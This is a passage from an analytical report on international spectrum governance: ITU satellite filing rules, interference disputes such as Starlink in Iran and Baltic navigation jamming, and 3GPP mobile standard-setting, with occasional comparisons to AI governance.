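The limits for handsets are 4 decibels looser than those for base stations, at −29 dBW initially and −35 dBW later. Even the later, stricter limit for base stations allows about 22 times the leakage that NOAA and NASA thought safe.

The negotiators delayed the stricter limit because they expected 5G to do little harm until it was widespread. But Renee Leduc, a weather consultant quoted in SpaceNews, pointed out that companies need not replace equipment they install before the deadline, so the delay gives them an incentive to build faster.

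The evidence since then is mixed. The FCC points out that nearly 40,000 fixed microwave links operate just below the weather band under the old −20 dBW limit, and that nobody has shown they disturb the sensors. This is some reassurance, but fixed links send narrow beams between two points. A 5G network may put thousands of stations and phones within a single sensor's view, as a National Academies committee warned. The FCC called such concerns speculative because nobody knew how many devices there would be.

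All sides measured leakage in the same unit, and a laboratory could measure it for any one transmitter. But they disagreed about how many transmitters companies would build and how much forecasting accuracy was worth giving up for mobile capacity, and measurements could not resolve those disagreements. Governments negotiating over dangerous AI capabilities would not even have a shared unit of measurement.

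Countries were also slow to put the compromise into national law. The WRC-19 limits took effect in the United States only in January 2025, more than five years after the conference. The European Union had moved to the stricter −39 dBW limit a year earlier, which was easier for it because its 5G band starts higher, above 25 gigahertz.

### How a satellite gets its frequencies

A company can't apply to the ITU directly. A British satellite operator, for example, goes to Ofcom, which sends the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau a filing that describes the planned orbit, frequencies, power and coverage. The date the Bureau receives the filing determines the system's place in the queue and starts a seven-year time limit.

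The Bureau checks the filing against the Radio Regulations, works out which countries' systems it might affect, and publishes the result. Those countries normally have four months to respond. The two sides then coordinate, meaning their engineers negotiate changes, such as lower power or a differently shaped beam, until both systems can operate. Most of the burden falls on whoever filed later.

Next, the government notifies the Bureau of the final frequency assignments. If they pass examination, the Bureau records them in the Master International Frequency Register, and operators of later systems must respect them. A neighbour can't block an entry for ever by refusing to finish coordination, because the Bureau can record the assignment anyway. But if the satellite then causes harmful interference to the neighbour's system, the operator must stop the interference immediately.

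The operator must bring the assignment into use before the seven years run out. For a single satellite, the operator must keep a working spacecraft in the right orbit for 90 days in a row. The same test would be far too easy for a constellation, since an operator could hold an assignment for thousands of satellites by launching one. WRC-19 therefore added deployment milestones for constellations in the main broadband bands.

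| Years after filing | Share that must be in orbit | Largest constellation allowed after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 per cent | 10 times the number in orbit |
| 12 | 50 per cent | Twice the number in orbit |
| 14 | 100 per cent | The number in orbit |

An operator that files for 1,000 satellites but has launched only 60 after nine years can keep a constellation of at most 600. The penalty follows automatically from the number launched, and the operator loses only the part of its claim that it has failed to support.

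Governments can ask the Radio Regulations Board, the ITU's twelve elected adjudicators, for more time. ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026) lists requests from seven governments to extend the deadline for bringing satellites into use, and one from Canada about a constellation's first milestone. Extensions can come with restrictions. Space Intel Report's *WRC-27* page reported in November 2026 that the ITU had given the European company Open Cosmos a later deadline but halved its planned constellation.

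The Bureau misses deadlines too. In March 2026 it was taking 14 months to process a request for coordination, instead of the four the rules require. The operator's seven-year time limit keeps running during processing, so an operator could lose a sixth of its time before the Bureau formally named the countries the operator must negotiate with. The delay had been shrinking since May 2025. The Bureau's director told the Board that a hiring freeze had threatened this progress but that recruitment had since improved. Any register of computing power would need enough staff to avoid similar delays.

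### Queues and plans

A geostationary satellite orbits about 35,800 kilometres above the equator and takes one day to go round, so it stays over the same spot and a fixed dish can point at it. Satellites that use the same frequencies have to be spaced apart, which limits how many fit in this orbit. Giving orbital positions to whoever claims them first led to the developing countries' complaint that Krasner described.

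*Latecomer Cost Handicap*, by the economist Harvey Levin, examined this complaint in the 1980s. Early arrivals had filled much of the C-band, at around 4 and 6 gigahertz. Newcomers faced moving up to the Ku-band, at roughly 11 to 14 gigahertz, where rain weakens signals more. Keeping the same quality there could take six times the power and, even with better signal processing, cost up to three times as much. Accepting a link that worked 99.7 per cent of the time instead of 99.9 would have limited the increase to a doubling, but many of these countries were in the rainy tropics and resented second-class service.

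At a United Nations space conference in 1982, several developing countries proposed that some rich countries leave the C-band and move to higher frequencies at their own expense. The rich countries resisted, and Brazil arranged for the proposal to be withdrawn. The alternative was to reserve capacity for every state, including those that could not yet build a satellite. The ITU had already adopted plans of this kind for satellite television. In 1988 it extended the idea to other communications satellites in certain bands, giving each member state an orbital position and frequencies to cover its own territory. Most other satellite bands remained first come, first served.

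Critics objected that plans waste capacity. A reserved orbital position may stay empty for decades while an operator elsewhere could use it, and a plan has to assume a level of technology that soon becomes outdated. Critics could also argue that latecomers benefit from other countries' early spending. Levin reports that Intelsat's annual investment cost per telephone circuit fell from $32,500 in 1965 to $662 in 1986.

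But a queue can cause waste too. Levin describes a "land-rush" in which operators launch too early because they fear rivals will claim the place first. Talk of a plan can make this worse by giving operators a reason to hurry before the plan takes effect.

The plans reserved capacity for latecomers, but almost four decades after the 1988 plan, some of the countries it was meant for are still trying to turn their reservations into satellite services. In early 2026, the Bureau was processing eight submissions from Angola, on behalf of the Southern African Development Community, under a special procedure meant to help such countries obtain usable capacity in the planned bands. Countries are now having the same argument about higher frequencies, and the agenda for WRC-27 includes equitable access to bands between 37.5 and 51.4 gigahertz.

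### Paper satellites

A place in the queue costs little to claim and may be worth a lot, so governments file for satellites that nobody has the money to build. In the late 1980s Tonga, which had no satellites, filed for 16 geostationary positions. After Intelsat objected, Tonga settled for fewer and set out to rent them to foreign companies. In 2021 Rwanda filed for constellations of more than 300,000 satellites, many times the number then in orbit.

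Filings for satellite systems that may never exist are known as paper satellites. They create work for later applicants, who must coordinate with those systems anyway. The ITU responded by charging processing fees and requiring operators to name the manufacturer and launch company they have contracted. It later added the 90-day test and the constellation milestones. The Board can also cancel a registered assignment that is not in regular use, and its March 2026 agenda included one request for such a cancellation.

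Ofcom's *Updates to procedures for the management of satellite filings* shows how a national regulator applies these rules to companies. Britain is adding the milestones to its own procedures, along with limits on how far satellites may stray from their declared orbits and a duty to keep reporting after the last milestone. These measures make false claims harder to keep, but they do less to prevent them, because the first milestone falls nine years after filing. Until then, other operators have to plan around a constellation that may not exist.

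### Power limits for low-orbit constellations

Constellations such as SpaceX's Starlink orbit a few hundred kilometres up and use many of the same frequencies as geostationary satellites. A low-orbit satellite will sometimes pass through or near the line of sight of a dish pointed at a geostationary one. Because the low-orbit satellite is much closer, even a modest signal from it can drown out the one the dish is meant to receive.

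The Radio Regulations forbid constellations to cause unacceptable interference to geostationary networks, and since 2000 they have expressed this as a limit on equivalent power flux density (EPFD). For signals coming down to a dish, the formula is:

EPFD = 10 log₁₀ [ Σᵢ 10^(Pᵢ/10) × Gₜ(θᵢ) / (4πdᵢ²) × Gᵣ(φᵢ) / Gᵣ,max ]

The sum covers every satellite in the constellation that is visible from the dish. For satellite *i*, Pᵢ is the power it feeds to its antenna, in dBW within a set bandwidth, Gₜ(θᵢ) is how strongly that antenna concentrates power towards the dish, and dᵢ is the distance in metres. Together these give the power arriving at the dish per square metre. The last fraction divides the dish's sensitivity in the satellite's direction by its sensitivity straight ahead. A satellite in the centre of the beam therefore counts in full, while one off to the side, where the dish is a thousand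 times less sensitive, counts for a thousandth.

The rules also allow higher levels for tiny fractions of the time. The Bureau uses software to check whether each constellation stays within the limits.

Suppose four satellite constellations share a band and, at the same moment and the same dish, each produces exactly the level L that the rules allow one system. The dish receives four times as much power as it would from one constellation. In decibels, the total is L + 10 log₁₀(4), or about 6 decibels above L, even though every operator is within its own limit. To bring the total back down to L, each would have to cut its contribution to a quarter.

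The rules also set a separate, joint limit for all satellite constellations together, but no operator can tell from its own data whether the group has exceeded it. Operators would have to pool their figures and agree on who reduces transmission power. A joint cap on several countries' computing power would require those countries to pool their figures in a similar way. The ITU adopted its joint limits in 2000 and created a process for operators to consult each other, but how to apply the limits remains unresolved more than 25 years later, according to *Modernizing Spectrum Sharing for Satellite Broadband* (2026) from the FCC, the American regulator.

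### The dispute before Shanghai

SpaceX and Amazon want looser limits, saying the present ones assume satellites from the 1990s. Modern satellites steer narrow beams, and many geostationary links now adjust their data rate when conditions worsen. The FCC argues that the old limits effectively let a constellation use only one satellite at a time to serve an area on a given frequency, when eight could do so without serious harm. It says capacity could rise by 100 to 700 per cent, a range it takes from SpaceX and Amazon.

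Geostationary operators such as SES, Viasat and Eutelsat reply that their satellites can't move out of the way and need firm limits. Viasat adds that the rapid growth of low-orbit constellations shows the limits haven't held them back much.

At WRC-23, ten states in the Americas, including the United States, backed a proposal to put the limits on the 2027 agenda. The conference refused but allowed studies, which it said should inform WRC-27 "without any regulatory consequences". It was unclear what that phrase meant. In Communications Daily's *Satellite EPFD Fight Expected Before FCC and During WRC-27 Prep* (2024), a lawyer who had attended noted that each conference is sovereign, so WRC-23 could not bind the next one and the subject could return by another route.

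The studies have gone badly. At a two-week meeting in May 2025, the ITU working party held four sessions on the subject and spent three of them introducing the documents. Its chair said the participants could not even agree on a title for the compiled text. The FCC, which is not a neutral party, blames delaying tactics.

The United States then acted alone. In early 2026 the FCC exempted SpaceX and Amazon from the limits over American territory, and on 30 April it replaced the limits there for constellations in general. Operators must now negotiate in good faith. If they can't agree, a constellation may cut the average data rate of an adaptive geostationary link by up to 3 per cent, and may make a link unavailable for a further 0.1 per cent of the time, or about nine hours a year. It must also stay at least 3 degrees from the line between a dish and its geostationary satellite. Separate limits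 protect links that can't adapt their data rate, such as many television feeds.

The technical case for loosening the limits somewhat is fairly strong. SES, which opposed the FCC's approach, agreed that the limits in one part of the band were too strict. DirecTV, another critic, simulated a SpaceX test in Bogotá and found that the extra unavailability stayed within 0.1 per cent, although it wanted more study of brief interruptions. The case is weaker on the combined effect of several constellations, for which the FCC set no limit because, it said, nobody had shown a need for one. If four constellations each reduced a link's data rate by 3 per cent and the losses simply added up, the link would lose about 12 per cent.

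The new American rules don't break the treaty, because the Radio Regulations let a state accept higher levels on its own territory. But they do change the bargaining. SpaceX and Amazon can use them while the talks continue, and, as Krasner would have predicted, a country with a large market and the leading companies has less need to wait for consensus. Geostationary operators warned of a patchwork of national rules. The FCC accepted that this might happen but judged that the benefits to Americans were greater.

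In June 2026, European regulators seemed willing to leave the international limits alone for now, but by October Ofcom was asking the ITU to ease them. Via Satellite's *China's Home Field Advantage at WRC-27 Worries US Operators* (2026) quotes Alex Epshteyn of Amazon's satellite business, who thinks that a four-year cycle can't keep up with the space industry and that consensus makes new approaches very difficult.

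WRC-27 will meet in Shanghai from 18 October to 12 November 2027, according to de Selding in *At WRC-27, Round 2 on power limits to keep LEOs from interfering*. By tradition, the host country nominates the chair, who guides the search for compromises. At WRC-19, China's 183 delegates already outnumbered the United States' 167. Koh advises American delegates to assume their hosts will monitor their devices and to settle as much as possible before they arrive.

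## What happens when one country's signals disrupt another's?

A country whose services suffer harmful interference can file a complaint under the Radio Regulations. Interference counts as harmful if it endangers a safety service, or if it seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts any other service that follows the regulations. The ITU helps the two governments find the source and agree on a remedy, but it has no power to shut down a transmitter.

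### How a complaint works

A French complaint that ended in February 2026 shows how such disputes usually go. Pirates in Iraq were looking for unused gaps in the channels of Eutelsat 70B, a communications satellite, and transmitting through them. Their signals spilled into neighbouring channels that other users had paid for. The French administration traced the signal to Iraq, decoded it and wrote to its Iraqi counterpart. After receiving no reply, it asked the Radio Regulations Board for help. Iraq acted before the Board met, and the interference stopped.

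The first step is to find the source. On land, monitoring stations in different places each measure the direction a signal comes from, and the transmitter is where lines drawn in those directions cross. Engineers also need to check the affected receiver, because one with poor filters can pick up strong signals from a neighbouring band even when the transmitter there is within every limit.

The complaining administration then sends the other administration a report with technical details, such as the frequency and times of the interference. The recipient must acknowledge the report by the quickest means available. If the interference affects a safety service, the recipient must also investigate promptly, take any necessary action and respond.

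If this fails, the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau can write to both governments, arrange a meeting or organise an international monitoring campaign. In a campaign, at least three stations, preferably in different regions, monitor the same frequencies at the same times for three weeks. A campaign in 2021 identified interference about 70 per cent of the time, according to ITU minutes from March 2026. The Bureau treats campaigns as a last resort because they take so much work.

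Two countries can monitor the same frequency and get conflicting results. Britain complained that a transmitter in China was disrupting BBC shortwave broadcasts, including those on 15,295 kilohertz. China said its monitoring stations had picked up only the BBC on that frequency. Britain saw no point in another meeting until China admitted the interference and its source. A Board member observed that the two countries had not monitored at the same time, so intermittent interference could explain both results. Britain then checked the frequency every day from 26 March 2026 and found no interference. In July the Board thanked both countries for their cooperation, although China had never accepted responsibility.

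The Board normally meets three times a year. It decides what the rules require and urges governments to comply. A government can also ask the Board to publish a case on the ITU's website, under a resolution that member states revised in 2022. If the problem continues, the Board can report it to the next World Radiocommunication Conference.

The Board cannot fine a government or give orders to a company. It also cannot suspend a satellite system's registered frequencies when the system's government ignores a ruling on unauthorised terminals. It can, however, remove registered frequencies that nobody is using. According to ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026), the Board told the Bureau in July 2026 to delete the entries for a Chinese satellite network, BLMIT-1, after China did not respond to a request and two reminders for evidence that the network was operating.

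Few complaints get as far as the Board. According to the March minutes, the Bureau received 460 communications about interference or other breaches in the latest reporting period, but the Board discussed only a handful of disputes at that meeting. Some had been on its agenda for years.

### Starlink in Iran

Iran has never licensed Starlink's satellite internet service, but people smuggle in the small terminals and use them under subscriptions registered to addresses abroad. Iran first complained to the Board in March 2023 that the terminals were transmitting from its territory without its permission, which the Radio Regulations forbid. It did not claim that Starlink was disrupting Iranian stations.

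Resolution 22, which the World Radiocommunication Conference adopted in 2019 and revised in 2023, divides responsibility for unauthorised satellite terminals. The country where they operate must do what it can to stop them. The government that filed the satellite system with the ITU, called the "notifying administration", must limit terminals "to the extent practicable" to those the host country has authorised. If the host country reports unauthorised terminals that it can't stop, the notifying administration must cooperate as far as possible to resolve the problem. Norway was the notifying administration for Starlink, and the filing listed the United States as an associated administration.

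The argument has been about how much cooperation this requires. Starlink disabled the terminals that Iran identified. Norway and the United States said that Starlink's contracts already prohibited use in countries that had not authorised the service, and that checking the location of every terminal in the world was not feasible. Iran answered that it could not find small, portable devices across a large and mountainous country.

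ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services in the territory of the Islamic Republic* shows that the Board moved towards Iran's position over several meetings. In late 2023 it ruled that a prohibition in the terms of service was not enough. A few months later it noted that people who connected from Iran saw a warning in English and Persian, so the system could apparently detect their location. It also pointed out that Starlink had shut off unauthorised terminals in several other countries based on their location. In July 2025 it concluded that Resolution 22 implied a duty to use any available means, which could include locating and remotely disabling terminals.

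But the Board said that Starlink did not have to track every terminal licensed elsewhere or remove Iran from its coverage area. The Board also kept asking what Iran had done to find the terminals itself, and Iran gave few details.

Norway refused to make its operator act without an explicit requirement, and said the Board had no mandate to interpret what the 2019 conference had intended. In March 2026, the United States objected more broadly, arguing that governments had deliberately drafted the rules narrowly and that the Board was taking over their right to write them. It added that WRC-27 already had an agenda item on the subject, which showed that governments had not yet agreed on the duty the Board claimed to find.

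The Board replied that the ITU Constitution allows it to consider matters that its rules of procedure can't resolve. One member, Ms C. Beaumier, said that some governments had proposed amendments to Resolution 22 to spell out the notifying administration's duties, not because they thought the Board was wrong. The Board's reading fits the purpose of the resolution better, since a duty to cooperate achieves little if an operator can withhold the one tool that works. But because the duty was only implied, two reluctant governments had an easy reply, which the conference could have prevented by adding one sentence.

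Iran asked the Board to begin suspending Starlink's frequencies. In March 2026 the Board found Norway in breach and called on Norway and the United States, which by then was also a notifying administration, to have the terminals disabled. It also concluded that it had no authority to suspend frequency assignments over a government's failure to comply with Resolution 22. Board member E. Y. Fianko said that the Board had exhausted its tools and "did not have an enforcement mandate". Iran repeated its request in July, Norway and the United States sent no response, and the Board gave the same answer. The Board will report the problem to WRC-27, more than four and a half years after Iran's first complaint.

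The politics of the case make the Board's limited powers harder to regret. Iran said the terminals had helped "terrorist operations". The American submission described protests in Iran and the government's shutdown of the internet. During a shutdown, a smuggled terminal may be someone's only link to the outside world, so enforcing Iran's right to license transmitters would also help its government cut people off. Governments that object to this have a mainly political reason to resist the Board.

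### Navigation signals around the Baltic

Signals from GPS and other navigation satellites are extremely weak by the time they reach the ground, so they are easy to disrupt. A jammer drowns them out with a stronger signal, while a spoofer imitates them so that the receiver calculates a false position. Aircraft and ships navigate by these signals, and telecommunications networks use them to synchronise their clocks. The Radio Regulations prohibit both jamming and spoofing, and require governments to act immediately when they learn of interference with frequencies used for flight safety.

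Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Lithuania have complained to the Board about interference that measurements traced to Russian territory. By July 2025 the interference had spread over a larger area, and Finland and Lithuania were also reporting trouble with mobile phone networks. Russia had ignored some complaints and acknowledged others without taking further action, according to ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service (RNSS)*.

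According to ITU minutes of an online meeting with Lithuania on 12 March 2026, Russian officials said they were protecting nuclear power stations and other infrastructure against threats that relied on satellite navigation, as attack drones can. They said they were not trying to disrupt services in neighbouring countries. The interference might come from military installations, they added, and Article 48 of the ITU Constitution leaves states free to run military radio as they choose. Lithuania pointed out that the same article still requires military stations to prevent harmful interference. However, that requirement applies only "so far as possible", so a state at war has considerable scope to argue that it could not prevent the interference.

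The Board had already answered the main part of this defence in July 2025. It said that a military conflict between two nations could not justify ignoring their obligations to other countries, or endangering lives in countries "not party to the conflict". It has also treated the rules as still binding between Russia and Ukraine. Russia complained that since January 2025 Ukraine had been deliberately interfering with Yamal 402, a satellite that carries television and civilian communications. In July 2026 the Board urged Ukraine to comply with the rules, although Bureau staff had said in March that a country at war with Russia was unlikely to reply.

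The Board's reasoning and appeals have not stopped the interference around the Baltic. In March 2026, the three Baltic states said that the interference occurred every day and now reached the ground as well as aircraft at high altitude. Spoofing made up half of the interference in some areas. The Russian delegation said that a separate authority controlled the power and duration of the signals, and that talks between ministries would take three to six months. In July, Lithuania told the Board that the interference was continuing and that Russia had not responded to its reports.

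European complaints to Russia about communications satellites have gone somewhat better. Luxembourg reported in January 2026 that the interference with its satellites had ended, and France had reported none since March 2025. Sweden and Russia each named a contact point, and Russia promptly acknowledged a new complaint about the Astra 4A satellite. But that interference was still going on when the Board met in March. The channel that the United States and China announced for warning each other of AI incidents could likewise carry warnings promptly without the cause of an incident being fixed.

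### Israel's fifteen-minute limit

Jordan complained in 2024 that interference from west of its border was affecting satellite navigation, and Egypt made a similar complaint in early 2025. Israel offered to investigate, then said it had found no source on its territory that matched the descriptions. The Bureau arranged meetings between Israel and each of its neighbours on 10 July 2025.

Israel then promised to transmit only when there was a verifiable, immediate threat to lives or vital national infrastructure, and for no longer than 15 minutes. The Board heard in November 2025 that nobody had complained since the meetings, and it considered the cases resolved.

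This compromise let Israel keep jamming for the emergencies it cared about most, while airlines and ship crews in Jordan and Egypt could expect any disruption to be short. The time limit is also easy to check. A monitoring station in Jordan can time a transmission without any information about Israeli air defences, though the timing doesn't show whether the threat that prompted the transmission was real.

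Neither Jordan nor Egypt had a complaint of its own on the agenda at either of the Board's next two meetings. The promise may not be the only reason. Israel's war with Iran had ended in late June 2025 and a ceasefire in Gaza began in October, so Israel probably had less reason to jam. The lack of complaints also doesn't prove there was no interference.

### Italian FM radio

Some long disputes are between friendly countries. Italy's FM stations have disrupted radio in neighbouring countries for about 20 years, and Croatia alone has submitted some 11,700 reports. France, Malta, Slovenia and Switzerland have also complained. The GE84 Plan, a 1984 agreement, sets out which FM frequencies each country may use and where, but Italy has licensed stations outside the plan without coordinating them with its neighbours.

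To stop the interference, the Italian government would have to take frequencies away from broadcasters licensed to use them. Italian law and the courts had made this difficult, as Bureau staff understood it, so Italy offered to compensate stations that gave up their licences voluntarily. It has now abandoned that scheme and says it will use binding measures instead. It has also put digital radio stations on frequencies that the regional plan had not given to any country. These stations have caused no reported interference, but neighbouring countries fear a repeat of what happened with FM.

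In January 2026 the Bureau's director wrote to Italy's foreign minister. A department of the industry ministry replied with the news that the European Commission had opened an infringement procedure against Italy over the FM interference. If the Commission is not satisfied with a country's response, it can take the country to court, which may lead to large fines. Italy had therefore sent the Commission a detailed action plan, which it had not shared with the Board. Beaumier welcomed the plan but regretted that it had taken so long and had required pressure from the Commission.

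The threat of fines has not yet improved reception. In July 2026 the Board noted new cases of interference and more uncoordinated digital stations. France reported that, because of the infringement procedure, Italy had suspended their bilateral talks on FM, which were supposed to solve the problem. The Board reminded Italy that the procedure did not release it from its duties under the ITU treaties.

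Switzerland switched off some FM transmitters as part of a move to digital radio but lost many listeners, and it now plans to restore FM in 2027. That could bring back old conflicts with Italian stations.

Italy also told the Board that it wanted a more balanced distribution of frequencies, with room for a reasonable number of additional Italian stations. The Board answered that Italy's difficulties came from its own decision not to follow the 1984 agreement. Krasner's account suggests another view, that Italy is asking to renegotiate who gets which frequencies while using some it has not obtained through negotiation. Its neighbours have little reason to legalise stations that have been disrupting theirs for two decades.

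### Why some complaints succeed

Locating a transmitter that causes interference solves the problem only if the government responsible for it is willing to act. Radio seems well suited to self-enforcing rules because those harmed by a breach can detect it, but in the hardest of these disputes, the parties mostly knew where the signals came from. A Bureau official noted in March 2026 that nobody disputed the source of the Baltic interference.

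A country's willingness to stop interference depends a great deal on why the interference is happening. Iraq had no apparent reason to protect a pirate broadcaster. Russia believes that jamming protects its power stations from attack, and a letter from the International Telecommunication Union is unlikely to outweigh that. Israel had a similar motive but could meet its needs with short bursts of jamming, whereas Russia jams every day and a 15-minute limit might defeat its purpose. Italy's motive is weaker than either, but it has sustained the dispute for decades because the people who would lose their stations are Italian, while most of the listeners who would benefit are foreign.

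A government's relations with the complaining country also matter. Israel has peace treaties with Jordan and Egypt and reasons to preserve them. Russia has much less to lose in its relations with the Baltic states, which support Ukraine. Russia has a large stake in the ITU system and asks the Board to protect its own satellites, but this gives its neighbours little leverage because those satellites keep their registered rights no matter what Russia jams.

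Publicity is the main penalty the Board itself can impose. Norway and the United States evidently cared somewhat about it, since both raised concerns about the planned web page on the Starlink case. The Board published the page anyway, and the terminals stayed on. The European Commission is the only body in these disputes that can seek fines, and only against EU members. Even with that power, it has so far obtained only a plan from Italy, and no reduction in interference has been reported.

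There is a good case for a system without penalties. Nearly every state belongs to the ITU, and most follow its procedures even when in conflict with each other. After 28 February 2026, for example, the Bureau treated Iran as objecting to every new filing that might affect it, so that Iran would not lose its rights while it was not responding. By July Iran was sending its own comments again. In March the Board had also extended an Iranian satellite deadline at the same meeting where it considered Iran's complaint against Starlink.

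Penalties could damage this cooperation. If the Board suspended Starlink's frequencies, the satellites would almost certainly keep transmitting. The United States might stop cooperating with the Board, and other operators would still have to avoid Starlink's signals, with less help from the international register. When rules exist mainly so that everyone knows where everyone else is transmitting, keeping a violator in the system is often more useful than punishing it.

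But Krasner's argument implies that most operators would probably follow the frequency rules even without supervision, so high compliance is weak evidence of what governments do when they gain from breaking a rule. The Baltic case is more informative. The system failed to protect aircraft there, even though its rules on flight safety are among its strictest. A developer or government that expected to gain from breaking an AI safety agreement would be closer to Russia's position than to an ordinary radio operator's.

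## How do competing companies write one mobile standard?

Unlike a jammer, a phone works only if the network can process its messages, so companies that make phones and network equipment need a common standard. But each company would prefer one built around its own inventions. A new generation of mobile networks has arrived roughly every ten years since the 1980s, and the companies have had to bargain again each time.

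### From national networks to GSM

When the first analogue mobile networks were built, most countries chose their own frequencies and many chose their own standards, so a phone bought in one country rarely worked in another. In 1982 European telephone administrations began planning a shared digital system, GSM. Manufacturers hesitated to develop equipment that no operator had promised to buy, so operators had no equipment to plan their networks around. In September 1987, operators from 13 countries signed a memorandum promising to open GSM networks in 1991. Because they made the promise together, none had to fear building an expensive network that its neighbours' customers couldn't use.

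Governments also applied pressure. *Wireless Infrastructure* (Cowhey and Aronson, 2009) describes how European ministers required a single band for GSM and adopted policies that in practice obliged operators to use it. The ministers wanted a popular success to show voters what an integrated Europe could do. GSM had a billion users by 2004 and two billion by June 2006.

Japan protected its manufacturers at home by picking a digital standard different enough from everyone else's to keep foreign suppliers out, but the standard never did well abroad. The United States let operators choose, and they split between TDMA, which gives each phone a short time slot in turn, and CDMA, which lets many phones transmit at once on the same frequencies and separates their signals by code. The split slowed the growth of a national network, but it gave Qualcomm, a young Californian company that had developed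 CDMA for phones, its first large customers.

### The fight over 3G

European and Japanese companies wanted a single worldwide standard for the third generation, which would carry data as well as calls. They chose CDMA as its basis because it fitted more traffic into the same spectrum. Qualcomm held the essential patents, and many of its competitors were slow to realize that they would need to license them.

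Established suppliers such as Ericsson were used to licensing patents to each other for little or nothing. Qualcomm was too small to compete with them in manufacturing, so it insisted on royalties. The suppliers backed a variant, W-CDMA, that borrowed features from GSM. They said the changes improved performance, but they also hoped the changes would give them patents of their own to bargain with. Qualcomm considered the changes arbitrary and wanted a standard that its existing customers could upgrade to cheaply.

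The ITU could not adopt a standard unless the holders of the important patents agreed to license them, and Qualcomm refused to license W-CDMA. The Clinton administration took Qualcomm's side, despite objections from American operators that used GSM. The administration argued that no government should dictate an operator's technology, and pressed the ITU to approve either a single standard that CDMA operators could accept or several standards. The European Union worried that a compulsory standard might break new world trade rules, so it only required each member state to ensure that at least one operator used W-CDMA, hoping the rest of the market would follow.

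In March 1999 Ericsson took a licence from Qualcomm and bought its network-equipment business, and Qualcomm stopped opposing W-CDMA. The ITU then approved a family of 3G standards with three main members. W-CDMA suited operators with GSM networks, and CDMA2000 suited those that already used Qualcomm's technology. The third, the Chinese-backed TD-SCDMA, combined CDMA and TDMA.

China's government held back 3G until 2008, when it judged TD-SCDMA, the Chinese version, ready. It then gave each of its three operators a different version. By then, 3G customers in Japan had outnumbered 2G customers for about two years. Only a country with a huge home market could do this, which fits Krasner's argument about power. But market size did not make other countries adopt TD-SCDMA. By March 2008, the rival W-CDMA had 211 operators in 91 countries.

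The 3G dispute resembles the game in which two states each prefer their own standard. The players settled it with an option that is not in the table, declaring several standards legitimate and letting customers choose. This avoided a deadlock, but phones needed extra circuitry to work on more than one kind of network.

### Why 4G and 5G converged

In 2008 three technologies were competing to become 4G. Ericsson backed LTE, Qualcomm backed Ultra Mobile Broadband, and Intel backed WiMAX. Verizon, a leading American CDMA operator, had already chosen LTE. Qualcomm dropped its own candidate at the end of 2008, and WiMAX faded over the next few years, leaving LTE as the single 4G technology. Cowhey and Aronson had thought the planning was unlikely to produce one, which was a reasonable forecast after the 3G dispute. LTE came in a version that takes turns sending and receiving on the same frequency,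 as TD-SCDMA did, so China could join without giving up the way it used its spectrum. 5G had one main standard from the start.

Companies agreed on one standard mainly for commercial reasons. A phone can be sold only where it connects to the network, so a shared standard lets manufacturers sell the same phone everywhere. Mobile chips are expensive to design, and chipmakers want to spread that cost over as many phones as possible. Operators want several suppliers to bid against each other. Once most large operators lean towards one technology, a company that prefers another has more to gain from supplying the favored one than from holding out. Qualcomm, for example, could sell chips for LTE as readily as for its own design.

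This explains why 3GPP needs no penalties. Its members undertake only to use its results "to the extent feasible", and customers enforce the rest.

### How 3GPP reaches a decision

3GPP began as the partnership for writing the W-CDMA standard, while CDMA2000's supporters set up a separate one. 3GPP has no legal personality. To take part, a company must join one of its seven partner bodies and commit to contributing to the work.

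There are three top-level groups. One handles the radio link, another handles services and the overall system, and the third handles the phones and the core network (the central computers that route traffic and keep track of subscribers). The three groups hold plenary meetings in the same week four times a year. Working groups below them deal with narrower subjects. For example, the first radio working group designs the signals.

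Suppose Nokia wants to change how a phone reconnects after it loses a signal. Its engineers write a proposal, called a contribution, and present it to the relevant 3GPP working group. Other companies test the idea in their own simulations, object, and propose alternatives. If the working group agrees on a text, the plenary above it must still approve the change, and the minutes record what happened to every document, according to What the Spec's *Why standards exist, and who writes them*. Once a specification is under change control, delegates submit change requests and 3GPP's support staff edit the text, according to What the Spec's *How 3GPP is put together*. Companies don't edit the text themselves, so it is hard for anyone to slip in an unapproved sentence.

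Groups are supposed to decide by consensus. If they can't, the chair may call a vote. Under the procedures that 3GPP (2026) put into force in January, a proposal needs 71 per cent of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. For a vote at a meeting, at least 30 per cent of the companies on the voting list must be present.

The high threshold lets a minority block a proposal. If members cast 200 votes, a proposal needs 142, so 59 votes can block it. One corporate group can cast at most 16 votes, and at most 8 through any one regional body. Four groups voting at the limit would have 64 votes, enough to block a proposal even if the other 136 votes supported it. A company with a new idea therefore has to win over most of its rivals or trade something for their support.

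The chair also has some power over the outcome. When members must choose between two options, the chair splits the choice into two yes-or-no questions and decides which comes first. If more than 71 per cent would accept each option, the one voted on first wins. If neither reaches 71 per cent, both fail.

When a country or region has its own regulatory requirement, 3GPP must include it in the specifications as an option, and delegates are not supposed to debate whether it belongs there. This rule avoids disputes over such requirements and lets governments keep them without splitting the standard, much as footnotes do in the Radio Regulations.

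3GPP publishes its work in numbered releases, usually one and a half to two years apart. Work on a release passes through stages. Stage 1 sets out what a service must do for its users, stage 2 designs the system, and stage 3 specifies the messages that the machines exchange. At the end of each stage the group freezes the text. Jain and Chen (2026), in *3GPP Release 20*, give the dates for the latest additions to 5G, which follow an 18-month schedule:

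| Step in Release 20 (5G part) | Date of freeze |
|---|---|
| Stage 1 | June 2025 |
| Stage 2 | September 2026 |
| Stage 3 | March 2027 |
| Exact message formats | June 2027 |

After a freeze, companies may normally propose only corrections. *The IETF, and reading the record*, from What the Spec, notes that a plenary can still admit a new feature if it agrees that the exception is justified. Freezing lets a chip designer start work knowing that the text will mostly stay the same. An idea that misses one release can wait for the next, two years later, so companies that lose an argument have less reason to block everything.

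Members also limit the standard to what their machines need to exchange, and compete over what happens inside the machines. Equipment makers already use AI models to manage networks and process signals, but 3GPP (2025) reported no plans to specify the models themselves. The standard covers how an operator switches a model on or off, monitors its performance and collects data.

### What the ITU does

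The ITU describes what a new generation should achieve. For 6G, which it calls IMT-2030, it sets the performance requirements for the radio link and assesses whether each candidate technology meets them. 3GPP writes the detailed specifications and submits them as a candidate. IEEE ComSoc's *ITU-R WP5D IMT 2030 Submission & Evaluation Guidelines vs 6G specs* gives early 2029 as the target for proposals and mid-2030 as the deadline for the full specifications.

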